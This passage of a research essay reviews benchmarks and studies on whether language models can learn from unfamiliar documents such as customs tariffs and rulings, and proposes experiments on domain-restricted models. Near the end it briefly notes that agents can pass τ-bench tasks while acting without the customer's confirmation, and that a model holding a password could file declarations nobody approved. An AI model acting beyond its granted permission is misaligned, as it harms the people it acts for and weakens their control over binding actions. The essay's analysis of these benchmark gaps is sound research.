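*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) is a much larger test of whether models can learn from unfamiliar text. Each context contains the new knowledge that its tasks require, so models don't need to search for it or use a retrieval system. Experts wrote the 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. They invented some of the material, altered real material, or chose subjects too new or obscure for models to have learned much about. In one kind of task, a model reads about the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents and legal principles, and then decides cases under it.

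Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and people who checked 100 of its judgements found that more than 90% were accurate. *ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can therefore follow the main line of reasoning correctly and still fail because it missed a few scattered requirements.

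Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When they removed the contexts, it solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. An ordinary model's concepts were therefore almost useless for these tasks without the documents, but this does not show how well a model that lacked those concepts could use the documents.

The published scores have not risen much. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result, from a method that used GPT-5.1. Stronger models have come out since then, and the paper tested newer models, including GPT-6-Luna, but on CL-bench Life, a separate set of 405 tasks based on real-life contexts. The figures for the original benchmark are therefore best read as describing models from late 2025.

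CL-bench has two groups of legal tasks, and the difference between them matters more here than the overall score. In the "legal & regulatory" tasks, the context resembles a reference manual, and the model has to find explicit provisions and apply them. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the "legal advisory" tasks, the model has to work out who the relevant parties are, weigh evidence and reason from legal principles to a conclusion. Every model did worse on these, Qwen 3 Max by more than 25 percentage points.

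The tariff schedule is the first sort of document, with explicit categories, notes and exceptions. The ruling is closer to the second, because its usefulness for a new case depends on which of the official's reasons mattered. If the same difference holds for a domain-restricted model, the model would probably handle the schedule better than the ruling.

Another possible explanation is that advisory tasks may leave more room for a grader to find something missing, since good legal advice has to cover more than a correct reading of one provision. Text length is an unlikely explanation, judging by the larger categories to which the two groups belong. Contexts with rule systems, which include the regulatory ones, average 12,200 tokens, while those with domain knowledge, which include the advisory ones, average 8,300, so the easier legal tasks seem to come with longer texts.

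### Missing background or a long document

Every model in the CL-bench study had learned from ordinary text, so none of their failures came from lacking the concept of a law. A domain-restricted model could fail in all the same ways, and might fail in others too. To measure the effect of a missing concept, a tester has to know how models fail when they have the concept.

One cause is the length of the input. Every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by more than 20 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

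Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something in it and 35.3% broke formatting instructions; many contained more than one kind of error. Stronger models tended to ignore less, but misuse appeared in at least 60% of failures for all ten models, and its share was about the same in the strongest as in the weakest. Attending to the right passage and using it correctly therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

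A few failures were refusals, usually with the explanation that the model had too little information. Dou and colleagues treat these as failures of comprehension because the context contained everything necessary. For a domain-restricted model, the same explanation might be true. A customs ruling contains everything a clerk needs, but a reader without a clerk's background would be right to report that something was missing. Such reports would be among the more useful outputs of a domain-restricted model, though refusals made up at most 3.3% of failures for any model tested.

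Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked more closely at why GPT-5.1 fails when it has the text. They tried twelve methods of searching the context, reorganising it or checking the answer, and none beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than one percentage point. GPT-5.1 evidently needed something other than better access to the content.

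Their explanation is that models overlook local specifications, the requirements in a document that an acceptable answer must meet. In their example, a 40,000-token context explains how to log anomalies in a stream of events. If an event number is missing, the log must contain a particular warning in a fixed form. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the warning has failed, even though the user's request does not mention the warning. Across the benchmark, a reader could infer only 23.3% of such requirements from the request, but could trace 95.5% of them to the task or its context.

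Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of all the criteria as specifications and 22.6% as content, and could not confidently classify the rest. Among the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion, 75.3% of the misses were specifications. GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of the criteria but solved 22.55% of the tasks, and Zhong and colleagues cite this gap to describe most failures as near-misses. Only about a fifth of the roughly 1,470 failures in their run were by a single criterion, so that description seems too generous.

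Specifications also do not appear to be harder than other criteria. The average of Zhong and colleagues' pass rates for the eight types of specification, weighted by the number of items in each type, is about 77%, close to the rate for all criteria. Specifications account for many failures mainly because there are so many of them. Pass rates were lower for some types, such as rules about completeness (65.9%) and rules about order (68.4%).

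The scoring makes small lapses expensive. A model that met each of 16.6 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve

$$0.95^{16.6} \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of tasks. At 76% per criterion it would solve about 1%. GPT-5.1 actually solved 22.55% in this run, so its errors must be concentrated in some tasks while it gets others entirely right. A low solving rate is therefore compatible with a good grasp of most of the text, though a customs office may be no more forgiving than the benchmark.

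Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list a document's requirements before answering, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair it. The lists covered 94.4% of the specifications that the graders would look for. This method raised GPT-5.1's score by 5.59 points to 28.1%, the figure that *Ask Before You Answer* cites. Other models improved by similar amounts. When the researchers swapped in lists from other tasks, GPT-5.1 did worse than with no list. GPT-5.1 still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks, even though it could identify nearly every stated requirement when asked.

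Writing out guidance in advance also helped in another study. The system in *From Context to Skills* (2026) practises on a context and writes down "skills", readable notes on how to use it. GPT-4.1 solved 16.5% of CL-bench tasks with these notes and 11.1% without them. Either method would probably help a domain-restricted model apply what a customs manual states, but it wouldn't necessarily help with what the manual leaves out, because a list of a document's requirements is drawn from the document.

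To isolate the effect of a missing concept, a tester could write pairs of documents with the same logic but different subjects. One might contain the rule "A batch with more than two additives needs a second firing, unless the furnace holds argon", and the other "A shipment with more than two invoices needs a second form, unless the broker holds a bond". The tester would give both documents to the domain-restricted model and to a control of the same design that had learned from ordinary text, and then calculate

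$$D = (C_I - R_I) - (C_P - R_P)$$

where $C$ and $R$ are the scores of the control and the restricted model, $I$ stands for the institutional document and $P$ for the physical one. If the control scores 80% on both documents and the restricted model scores 78% on the physical one and 50% on the institutional one, $D$ is 28 points. Failures that come from a long text or a complicated rule affect both documents, so they largely cancel out.

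The tester could then add thirty irrelevant pages to each document. If all four scores fell but $D$ stayed the same, length would be a separate problem. But $D$ might well grow, because a reader who does not know what invoices are for would find it harder to decide which pages to skip.

How well a restricted model can use a document depends as much on the question as on the document. The model could correctly answer whether a shipment with three invoices and no bond needs a second form by treating every noun as a symbol, as it could with the glorp. It could also answer that the ceramic may stay weak if nobody fires the batch again. But to answer what happens to the shipment if nobody sends the second form, it would have to know that an office can refuse to release goods, which the rule does not mention. I can't make a precise prediction, but the evidence so far suggests that $D$ would be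 small for questions about applying the rule and much larger for questions about what the rule leaves out.

A model trained mostly on physics may do better than the control on the physical document simply because it has had more practice with physics, which would inflate $D$. Training the control on the same amount of physics would reduce this problem.

### What the model makes of the roller's paperwork

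The laboratory's roller is alumina, costs $4,000 and comes from a manufacturer in Germany. Suppose the ruling in the archive is the one that classified silica oven rollers under 8514.90. The model can extract the code and the corresponding line of the tariff schedule fairly easily.

The model then has to decide whether the ruling applies to its own roller. Alumina and silica expand by different amounts and soften at different temperatures, so a materials model might conclude that a ruling about one has no bearing on the other. But if the official's reasoning rested on the roller being part of an oven, the material made no difference. Rulings usually include reasons, so the model has a fair chance of finding this if it looks for them instead of comparing the two rollers.

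Scientific papers often describe a rival explanation at length before rejecting it, and a ruling similarly sets out the importer's argument before the official's conclusion. A model that has read many such papers should therefore be able to tell which side prevailed in a ruling. It could still mistake the official's conclusion for a discovery about the roller. The official has decided how customs will treat the roller, and another official could have decided differently without making a measurement error.

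On the line for 8514.90, the model finds two rates, "Free" and 35%. Tables in materials science often give two values for the same material, such as its strength at room temperature and at 800 °C, so the model would look for the condition under which each rate applies. If the schedule's notes list the countries subject to the higher rate, the model can check that Germany is not among them and correctly choose "Free", without any concept of why a government would charge some countries more.

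That line may not mention the extra 10%. If the model finds the chapter that imposes it and the roller is not among the exceptions, the model might treat the 10% as a correction factor, which it would also know from materials handbooks. It would then multiply $4,000 by 0.1 and correctly report $400, and the laboratory's manager would have no reason to doubt that the model understood the schedule.

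A further question from the manager would reveal the misunderstanding. A correction factor belongs to the object, so the model might apply the same $400 to an identical roller bought from a supplier in Ohio. It might also add the $400 to what the laboratory owes the manufacturer, since the manufacturer is the only party in the documents that has asked for money. The schedule does not rule out either mistake, because the people who wrote it did not anticipate a reader who would make them.

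Outdated documents cause a similar problem. The melting point of alumina in an old handbook is still accurate enough for most purposes, but a signed order can change a duty overnight. A clerk with a schedule dated May 1, 2026 would check for a newer edition before relying on it in October. The model might see the date and give it no more weight than the date on a table of melting points.

The ruling raises the same difficulty, but here closer reading cannot solve it. If customs revoked the ruling two years later, the original text would not change. The model could extract every fact in it, apply its reasoning correctly to the alumina roller and still rely on a decision that was no longer in force. Only a reader who knows that officials can withdraw their decisions would think to look for a revocation.

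## How the benefit of retrieval varies with what a model already knows

A tariff schedule helps a clerk who knows customs law but has forgotten a rate. It might help someone who knows nothing about customs even more, because they have more to learn, or less, because they can't follow it. Retrieval should help the least-informed models most if it substitutes for knowledge, and the best-informed models most if it complements knowledge. In Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model, knowledge is a complement, because a firm's own research raises the share of outside knowledge it absorbs.

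Both effects can operate at once. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of a set of questions from memory. With documents in its context, it gets a share $r$ of the other questions right, but it also loses a share $l$ of the answers it had. Its gain in accuracy is

$$G = (1-k)\,r - k\,l$$

If $r$ and $l$ are the same for every model, $G$ falls as $k$ rises, and retrieval looks like a substitute for knowledge. But knowledge may also help a model read, in which case $r$ rises with $k$. If $r = k$ and $l = 0$, the gain is 9 points for a model that knows a tenth of the answers, 25 points for one that knows half and 9 points again for one that knows nine-tenths. A model that knows little can therefore gain a lot even if it reads badly, because it has a lot of room to improve.

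### Little-known people and films

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found an early case of substitution. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 14,000 questions using 16 templates, such as "In what city was X born?" and "Who was the director of X?" They estimated how well known each subject was from visits to its Wikipedia page, then tested ten models with and without a retrieved paragraph.

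Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, the best version of GPT-3 answered only 19% of the questions from memory, and a far smaller model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, beat it when given retrieved paragraphs. On popular subjects, retrieval helped the large models little and sometimes made them worse.

GPT-3 answered 34% of all the questions from memory. When it was given paragraphs retrieved by the embedding model Contriever, it gained correct answers to 17% of the questions and lost them on 10%, so $r$ was about 0.26 and $l$ about 0.29. The paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions it gained and 14% of those it lost. These figures imply that when GPT-3 did not know an answer and the paragraph contained it, it answered correctly nearly three-quarters of the time. For most of the questions it could not answer with or without retrieval, the search had not found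 a paragraph containing the answer.

This does not refute the theory of absorptive capacity, because the models lacked facts but had the concepts in the questions. A model never trained on text about an obscure film still has the concept of a director, so it can pick the right name out of a paragraph. Paragraphs about obscure and famous films are also much alike, so popularity changes $k$ but probably has little effect on $r$. Mallen and colleagues limit their findings to facts about particular people, places and things, and leave open whether the same holds for other kinds of knowledge, such as common sense.

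In the customs example, their result suggests a model that understands tariffs but has never seen the rate for alumina rollers would gain more from the schedule than one that had memorised the rate. None of the 16 templates tests anything like a model that lacks the concept of a duty.

### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models to control how much each one had learned. The models had between 30 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Singh and colleagues also built document stores of up to 20 billion tokens from parts of the same web collection that the models had not seen in training. They tested the models on nine benchmarks of school science, common sense, reasoning and short factual questions.

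The same search software chose five passages for each question, regardless of which model was answering. Well-informed models usually benefit more from query expansion, and this setup removes that advantage, so differences in the gain from retrieval come from how the models used the passages.

The main measure was gold-answer perplexity, which depends on the probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer. A perplexity of 1 would mean certainty, and higher values are worse. Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

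$$L = P - C\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

Here $L$ is the perplexity with retrieval and $P$ is the perplexity without it, so everything after the minus sign is the gain. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $R$ is the number of tokens in the document store, all in billions. $C$ sets the overall size of the gain, and $\eta$ controls how the gain grows with the store. The exponent $\delta$ describes how the gain changes with the size of the model, and $\zeta$ how it changes with the amount of training per parameter. The factors raised to these two powers both equal 1 for a model with a billion parameters and ten training tokens per parameter.

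The signs of the exponents distinguish the two hypotheses. Smaller models gain more if $\delta$ is positive, as substitution predicts, and larger models gain more if it is negative, as complementarity predicts. The table shows the size factor, $N^{-\delta}$, for two invented values of $\delta$, with the training ratio $D/N$ held fixed.

| Invented exponent | 0.3 billion parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
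|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| δ = −0.2 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The exponent $\zeta$ works the same way for training. A positive value means that models with less training per parameter gain more.

Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.604 and $\zeta$ was 0.258. At a fixed training ratio, a model with 0.3 billion parameters would therefore gain about twice as much as one with a billion, and a model with 3 billion would gain about half as much. Ten times as much training at the same size would cut the gain by about 45%. Both exponents were negative on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, although the formula fitted StrategyQA poorly.

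The exponents improve the formula's predictions only moderately. When Singh and colleagues predicted results they had left out of the fit, the average error was 6.29%, compared with 7.04% for a version in which every model gains the same amount from a given store and 9.24% for a version with no retrieval term.

A store with one token for each of the model's parameters typically gave 91% of the largest gain, so larger stores added little more. On every benchmark, the estimate of $\eta$ hit the upper limit that Singh and colleagues had set, so its exact value means little. With $\eta$ at that limit, expanding the store from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens raises the predicted gain by only 22%.

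### Likelihood and accuracy

The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the share of questions the models got wrong. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks, both exponents were negative, so larger models and models with more training gained more accuracy from retrieval. On the easier of two school science benchmarks, ten times as much training per parameter would reduce the gain in perplexity by about a fifth but triple the gain in accuracy. Singh and colleagues left out the other three benchmarks because the accuracy fits were unstable.

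An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the retrieved passage mentions carbon dioxide and oxygen. A small model's probability for "carbon dioxide" rises from 1% to 4%, but its probability for "oxygen" rises from 2% to 6%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still chooses "oxygen". In a larger model, the probability of "carbon dioxide" rises from 30% to 36%, while that of "oxygen" falls from 32% to 28%. The right answer is only a fifth more likely than before, but the model now chooses it.

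Accuracy changes only when a different option ranks first, so it can hide gradual progress, but that doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Singh and colleagues also used a score that compares the probabilities of all the options, and its exponents had the same signs as those for accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. Small models seem to use the passages to recognise what kind of answer is plausible, and larger ones are better at telling the right answer from the other options.

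Accuracy is the more relevant measure for the laboratory's paperwork. If a model has to choose between customs codes 6903.20 and 8514.90, making the correct code more likely doesn't help unless the model then chooses it. The evidence on accuracy favours complementarity, though it comes from models much smaller than those that developers now use as agents.

The passages in the study were also unreliable evidence. Singh and colleagues examined some of them and found that they were often on the right topic but did not contain the answer. When retrieval did help with factual questions, it was often because a passage supplied one number or name. For example, when asked how old a person must be to buy a BB gun, the model answered 5 without retrieval and 18 with it, because the retrieved text mentioned people over 18. The text also gave an age of 21 for handguns, so the model had to select the right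 age. The question is about a legal rule, but the model had trained on ordinary web text, which contains plenty of sales, permissions and age limits.

### Documents the model has already seen

Singh and colleagues also filled some of the stores with documents from the models' own training data. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, these stores produced 72% to 92% of the gain that unseen documents produced. So retrieval can help a great deal even when it returns only documents the model was trained on. Training on a document evidently does not store its contents in the weights in a form the model can reliably use.

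Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, reached a similar conclusion with a model from the Llama 3.1 family. They retrieved passages, used a second program to rank them by relevance, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Without retrieval, the model would have needed an estimated 3.56 times as much training computation to reach the same score. Meta has not published the details of Llama 3.1's training data, so Fang and colleagues could say only that the data probably included much of the retrieved text.

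A model can benefit from retrieving a document it didn't see in training. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, unseen documents helped more than familiar ones. The extra gain was largest for models with little training and almost disappeared as training increased, which fits the idea that retrieval substitutes for training. These results suggest that retrieval does more than remind models of things they once learned, so it could also help a domain-restricted model.

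Neither study shows what happens when the whole subject is new. Singh and colleagues drew the unseen documents from the same web collection as the training text, so a model that had never seen a particular page about tax had almost certainly seen others. For a domain-restricted model, the customs ruling would be new, and so would nearly everything that could have helped the model understand it.

### Whether small models use correct passages

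Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong passage or because the model misuses the right one. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried to isolate misuse by giving models passages that contained the answer. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Pandey first asked each model the questions without documents, then separately examined the ones it had answered correctly and incorrectly.

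Even with the passage, the models answered few of the questions they could not answer alone. The model with 360 million parameters got none right, and those with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters got 10.0%, 12.8% and 14.6% right. The passages also caused the models to get wrong some questions they could answer alone. The 7-billion-parameter model got 41.6% of these wrong.

That model had known 18.5% of the answers, so $k$ is 0.185 in the formula for $G$. With $r$ at 0.146 and $l$ at 0.416, the net gain is only about 4 points. With passages from an ordinary embedding search, $r$ fell to 0.080, $l$ rose to 0.512, and retrieval lowered accuracy by 3 points.

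Pandey concludes that small models are mainly limited by their ability to use documents, but the choice of passages may partly explain this result. A passage qualified if it contained the text of the answer, whether or not it answered the question. For a question whose answer is "Denmark", a passage about Danish football could qualify. The document store covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it contained a qualifying passage for 75.6% of the questions, so many of the matches were probably accidental. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be accidental, and reports that leaving out the weakest 15% of passages made almost no difference.

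The marking was strict as well. The answer "According to the context, the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the largest model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Another 24% of that model's failures were refusals, usually because it could not find the answer in the passage, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

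Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got very different results from two of the same models. They collected 300 news articles published after the models' training data ended, had another model write 600 questions about them, and supplied the passages that contained the answers. A language model marked the answers and accepted any with the same meaning as the correct one. People who checked 300 of its judgements agreed with 96.7% of them.

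| Model | Pandey's questions | Tang and colleagues' news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.6% | 69.8% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Pandey's figures exclude questions the models could answer alone, and Pandey ran compressed versions of the models, which may have been slightly worse. But these differences are too small to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Small models can evidently extract a recent fact from a short passage when the question was written from that passage.

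Model size mattered more when the answer required several facts. The larger Qwen model led by 4 points on questions about a single fact (74.0% to 70.0%) and by nearly 8 points on questions that combined facts (65.7% to 58.0%). It also answered slightly more questions correctly without the passages, so the two models gained about the same amount from them, 54 and 57 points.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren (2024) addresses the weakness in Pandey's test by checking whether a passage gives enough information to answer the question. When the information was sufficient, large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed very well, while smaller ones such as Gemma 2 still often invented an answer or declined to give one. When it was insufficient, the large models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, which is worrying for an agent with an incomplete set of customs documents.

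*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports that small models can misread a correct passage that mentions several people or things, because they tend to choose the one closest to the words of the question. In a similar case from Pandey, a model answered "Liam Neeson" when asked who directed *Schindler's List*. A model that read a tariff schedule this way might take the rate nearest to the words "furnace parts".

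### Separating ability from subject knowledge

Larger and more extensively trained models usually know more about every subject, but they also follow instructions better, keep track of more details and cope better with irrelevant text. Singh and colleagues' exponents combine these effects. A negative $\delta$ for accuracy could mean that knowledge of science helps a model use a passage about science, or that larger models read everything better. Only the first explanation would be evidence that a model without institutional concepts would struggle with institutional documents.

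General ability accounts for some of the variation in benefit. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models worked examples from one kind of reasoning problem before testing them on another. With examples of written proofs chosen by keyword, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 19.3 points lower on a logical deduction test than it did with no examples, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 9.3 points higher. Liu and colleagues describe this as an absorption threshold, a size above which models reliably benefit from such material. The puzzles required little subject knowledge, so knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

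This is encouraging for a domain-restricted model, which could be very large and have excellent general ability. If those are what matter, it should read a tariff about as well as any other model of its size.

A few experiments come closer to changing what a model knows while keeping its ability fixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models gained more from reading an abstract than an unfiltered model of the same size did. This is the expected result if documents substitute for prior knowledge, but the filtered models still had the basic concepts of biology.

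Tang and colleagues ran another such comparison by training a small set of additional weights on each news passage and attaching them to an otherwise unchanged model. The extra weights alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 15.8% to 20.3%, while putting the passage in the context raised it to 69.8%. With both, the model reached 77.2%. The passage added 54 points for the ordinary model and 57 points for the model that had already trained on the content. The passage also added more for the trained versions of the two smaller models, by 2 and 4 points.

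This is slight evidence of complementarity, and it does not depend on comparing a large model with a small one. But the extra training included questions and answers, so it may have given the models practice at the task. Tang and colleagues checked for this by training a general set of extra weights on similar questions about a mixture of documents. On two other benchmarks with correct passages supplied, document-specific weights did better than these general weights in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the general weights scored 7 points higher, so practice explains some of the benefit. The extra training also taught the models the content of the passage itself rather than the background needed to understand it.

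To separate the two properly, researchers would have to train models of at least two sizes on three sets of text. The first would be ordinary text. The second would leave out institutional documents but keep everyday talk of debts, promises and officials. The third would also leave out as much of that everyday talk as possible without ruining the models' English. The researchers would replace the removed text with the same amount of technical writing with similarly complicated conditions and exceptions. Models of the same size should then do equally well on physics reading tests. If they did not, the filtering would have damaged more than their knowledge of institutions.

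The test documents should describe the customs system of an invented country, and the researchers should give them directly to the models. No model could then know the answers in advance, so $k$ would be close to zero and $G$ would be close to $r$. A restricted model could not appear to benefit more just because it knew less beforehand. The table shows one possible result, with invented scores.

| Size | Ordinary text | No institutional documents | Everyday institutional talk also removed |
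|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 40% | 38% | 18% |
| 3 billion parameters | 60% | 58% | 50% |

In this example, both models lose 2 points when the documents are removed, so knowledge of actual customs rules hardly matters for reading new ones. When the everyday talk is also removed, the smaller model loses another 20 points and the larger one only 8. Subject knowledge would therefore matter, but general ability could make up for much of its absence. If the larger model also lost 20 points, there would be less reason to hope that a bigger domain-restricted model could solve the problem.

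Singh and colleagues' whole study took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so an experiment of this kind could be affordable. The greater difficulty is that models of this size may be unable to apply a complicated customs rule, whatever they have learned. All six scores would then be close to zero, and the researchers would need larger models or easier rules to learn anything about the missing concepts.

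## Acting on an institutional document

A reading test ends when the model answers, but the laboratory's furnace roller stays at the port until somebody enters a code, signs a form and pays the duty. In Zahra and George's terms, a model that understands all the documents has potential capacity, but it has realised capacity only if it can use them to get the roller through customs.

Suppose the model summarises its documents for the laboratory's manager without a single mistake. The table lists some decisions that the summary leaves open.

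| Correct summary | Decision that remains |
|---|---|
| Refractory ceramic goods go under 6903.20 and parts of electric furnaces under 8514.90. | Which code to enter |
| The customs form is due within ten days of the goods' arrival. | Whether to file now or wait for better information |
| The broker acts only for clients who have authorised it. | Whom to ask for the authorisation, and how soon |
| Officials may question a classification. | What evidence to keep, and how to reply |

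A summary can give both codes and the case for each, but the form has room for only one. An importer who gets only the first six digits right has understood much of the tariff but may still pay the wrong duty. In the tariff test by Yang and colleagues, the best agent got the first two digits right for 82% of products, the first six for 62% and all ten for 47%.

### Agents that follow a written policy

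*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests ordinary models on similar work in customer service, for a simulated shop and airline. One language model plays a customer with a particular goal. The model being tested serves that customer and is given a policy document and tools that read or change a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks.

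Yao and colleagues then removed the policy. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only to 56.8%, which suggests that the model had mostly been using common sense to operate the tools. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, and the model's score there fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

Common sense in a shop includes a lot of institutional knowledge, for example that customers can return goods and that a refund goes to whoever paid. A domain-restricted model would have much less of this knowledge, so it would depend on the policy even for the tasks GPT-4o could do without it. The policy might not be enough, because its writers had no reason to explain what a refund is.

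Leading models now routinely score above 80% in the shop and the airline, according to *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks. A newer test, described in the paper *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the laboratory's problem. It simulates a bank with 698 documents, which the agent has to search while it talks to the customer. Many of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right page cannot take the right action. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

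Without the documents, agents completed about 2% of the bank's tasks. The best agent with search, based on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5%. Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search by putting exactly the documents each task required in the context. The best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. The remaining failures therefore came from how the agents used the documents. The test does not ask agents to explain the documents, so it does not measure how often an agent understood a policy and then did the wrong thing.

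Newer models do better. Sierra reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 with search, and Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 51.3%. Some of these tests used different search tools, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The best agent still fails nearly half the tasks, though it presumably learned about accounts, fees and disputes in training. A domain-restricted model would face the same difficulties without that background.

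The laboratory also gets only one attempt at each declaration. Given the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 26.8% of the bank's tasks in all of four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the figure would have been

$$0.397^4 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5%. The model must therefore complete some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. That would suit a manager who knew in advance which tasks were which, but a new kind of shipment gives her no record to judge by.

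### Choosing rules and ordering steps

An agent given the right rules can still leave one out. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave models the rules for airline baggage fees, American income tax and basketball player trades, then tested them on 816 problems. The best model, o1-preview, solved 54% of the easiest baggage problems and 21% of the hardest. On the hardest, it used 86% of the relevant rules and applied 96% of those correctly, but missing one rule usually makes the total wrong.

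The models most often overlooked rules that apply only in certain conditions. In one case, a bag was both too heavy, which costs $200, and too large, which costs $30. The airline charges whichever fee is higher, but the model added them and charged $230. With the basketball rules, models confused similar rules that apply to teams in different financial positions. Irrelevant rules in the context also lowered the scores.

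These models are two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a tariff has the same features that led to them. The extra 10% on the roller has exceptions, the rules for machine parts resemble the rules for the materials they are made of, and most of the schedule covers other goods. A materials model might find it especially hard to tell which of two similar legal rules applies, because the answer often depends on an institutional fact, such as who owns the goods.

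Agents also have to carry out steps in the right order. In one of the bank's tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In the shop, the agent can use its exchange tool only once per order. GPT-4o had this rule in its instructions throughout, but it exchanged one item as soon as the customer agreed and then could not exchange the second.

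Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures at the bank, so the shares are approximate. Taking steps in the wrong order caused about 5% of the failures, and believing the customer too readily caused another 4%. In one case, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but many agents paid out the credit after the customer claimed the bank had approved it. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions together caused about 23%.

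An agent must also notice when a plan has stopped working. Sierra found that weaker agents search at the start and then stick to what they found, while the strongest search again whenever the customer says something new. When a customer grew more frustrated, for example, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for passing the case to a person. A domain-restricted model might do well at this if the new information is about a cracked roller, but it would be less likely to see why a change in the broker's tone, or a letter from a different office, should make it search the archive again.

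### What clerks know and nobody has written down

Acting well takes procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced clerk may be able to tell from an officer's question that a one-line reply will do, without being able to explain how. This skill is much harder to record than a fact that nobody has written down yet, such as that the officer who handles ceramics does not work on Fridays. The clerk could write that fact down in a few seconds, and a model could then retrieve it.

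Practice can also differ from the written procedure. According to World Customs Organization figures quoted by Zhang and colleagues, importers and exporters file more than a billion customs declarations a year, so officers presumably cannot study each one. An officer with a long queue might pass forms from brokers she knows and look harder at those from newcomers. The laboratory would then have a good reason to use an established broker, but the tariff would not mention it.

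The written record is also a skewed sample of what customs offices do. *ATLAS* (2025) is a collection of 18,731 American customs rulings on 2,992 codes. A code appears only if somebody disputed it or asked for clarification, so codes that everyone agrees on are missing. A clerk knows the routine cases because she has handled them. A model that learned about customs from rulings would mostly have seen cases where someone was unsure, and it might prepare a legal argument for a shipment that would have cleared without question.

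An ordinary model would not know the habits of a particular port either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that organisations have internal knowledge that was not in their models' training data. But an ordinary model was trained on enough text about offices to expect such habits, so it may ask about them. A materials model has some preparation, because written laboratory protocols often omit the tricks that make an experiment work. It could infer that a customs manual has similar omissions, but it would still have to realise that some of them concern officers' choices, which an importer can sometimes influence.

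### Knowing what a form means and having the power to sign it

A model could understand every line of the customs form and still lack the standing to sign it. Standing here means the legal power to act for oneself or for somebody else, for example by making a declaration that binds the laboratory. The laboratory's manager can sign for it even if she has never read the form, while a customs lawyer from another firm cannot, however well she knows the rules. In Searle's terms, standing is a status function, which means it depends on what other people accept, so a model cannot acquire it by reading.

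Access is also different from permission. If the manager stores her password in the model's tools, the model can file a declaration in her name, and the customs website will accept it without checking whether she agreed to it. τ-bench scoring has a similar gap, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy, but it can still pass because the database ends up in the right state.

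Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. Zhou and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer because its chatbot gave incorrect guidance. The laboratory will likewise face the consequences if the materials model misdescribes the roller, and Zhang and colleagues say these can include civil penalties.

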